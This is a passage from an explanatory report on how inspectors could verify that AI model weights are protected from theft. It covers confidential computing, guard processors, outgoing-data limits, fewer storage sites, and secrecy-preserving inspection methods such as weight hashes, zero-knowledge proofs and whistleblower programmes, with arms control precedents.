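- the developer stores the weights only in encrypted form;
- a chip that wants to run the model sends a signed report of its identity and the software it has loaded;
- a separate server checks the report against a list of approved hardware and software, and releases the decryption key only if they match;
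- the chip decrypts the weights inside a protected area that the machine's other software, and ideally its operator, cannot read.

An inspector could then check the list of approved software and the software itself instead of trusting every administrator. Nvidia already offers confidential computing on some of its AI chips. Apple has used a related approach since 2024 in the servers that run some of its AI features. It publishes the software for outside researchers to examine, and its phones will not send data to a server running anything else. That system protects users' data, not the model's weights, but it shows that a company can run servers limited to approved software on a large scale.

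Such hardware is not yet a reliable defence against states. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced governments. Security researchers have repeatedly published flaws in confidential-computing products from major chip makers. Some of these flaws matter mainly when the attacker has physical access to the machine, so they are less worrying if the thief is remote than if the weights sit in a foreign data centre or the thief works in the data centre. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-proof module for holding weights eighth.

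More ambitious designs would put a guard processor next to each AI chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, to monitor all the data going in and out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Ansari is less optimistic about hardware that meters computation, citing an assessment that found no working prototypes. Nobody has yet established how much a guard processor would slow a chip down.

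A physical limit on outgoing data is simpler. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to the outside that could still carry text. The limit is meant to keep the chips out of a large training run, but it would also slow the theft of weights. At one megabit a second, sending out a terabyte would take about 93 days. An inspector could test the limit by timing the transfer of a file of random numbers, without seeing any weights or code. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary limits on outgoing data where it keeps its weights.

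Keeping weights at fewer sites helps both the developer and the inspector. If each site had an independent 2% chance of a theft in a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one theft that year would be 6% with three sites and 64% with 50. However, having fewer sites means slower service for distant customers and more disruption when a site fails.

| Check | What it can show | Readiness |
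| --- | --- | --- |
| Audit | Who can reach the weights, and whether settings follow the rules | Possible now, without an agreed standard |
| Penetration test | That at least one way in exists | Possible now |
| Tamper-evident logs | That nobody has altered the recorded history | Possible now |
| Confidential computing | That only approved hardware and software receive the key | On sale, but doubtful against states |
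| Physical limit on outgoing data | The fastest rate at which weights could leave over the network | Needs minor changes to existing technology |
| Guard processor | What goes in and out of each chip | Still in development |

None of these checks can rule out copying. They show only that the weights would have been hard to steal by the routes the inspector examined while the protection was in place.

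### Inspection without giving away secrets

An inspector's notes on a developer's defences are themselves worth stealing. The risk of theft is manageable when the inspector works for the developer's own government or for an auditor under contract, but it could prevent an agreement between rival states.

Arms control inspections have also risked exposing secrets. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the United States rejected a proposed method of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it might expose proprietary information. Governments accepted more intrusion under START I, a nuclear arms treaty. American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors could stay at certain of each other's sites around the clock and examine every vehicle or container large enough to hold a banned item. Because missiles are big, this rule kept inspectors away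 from most secrets. A similar rule for model weights would be far more intrusive, because inspectors could search anything large enough to hold a disk, including pockets.

Several proposals would let an inspector confirm a fact without learning the secrets behind it. A developer could register a short code computed from its model's weights. The code reveals practically nothing about the model, but changing even one number in the weights would change the code, so an inspector could use it to confirm that a model is the registered one. Zero-knowledge proofs let someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also proposes data centres that both sides trust not to leak, where inspectors could rerun part of a developer's work, but calls this "a tall order". These methods would help inspectors confirm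 which model a developer runs and how the developer uses it. They would not rule out other copies, because a stolen copy produces the same code as the original.

People may therefore remain the best source of information about secret copies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and they need no new technology. The cases that Wasil and colleagues review support this. Defectors exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, and an Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002. A stolen model is easier to hide than either programme, but a state that wants to make much use of it still needs engineers who know about it.
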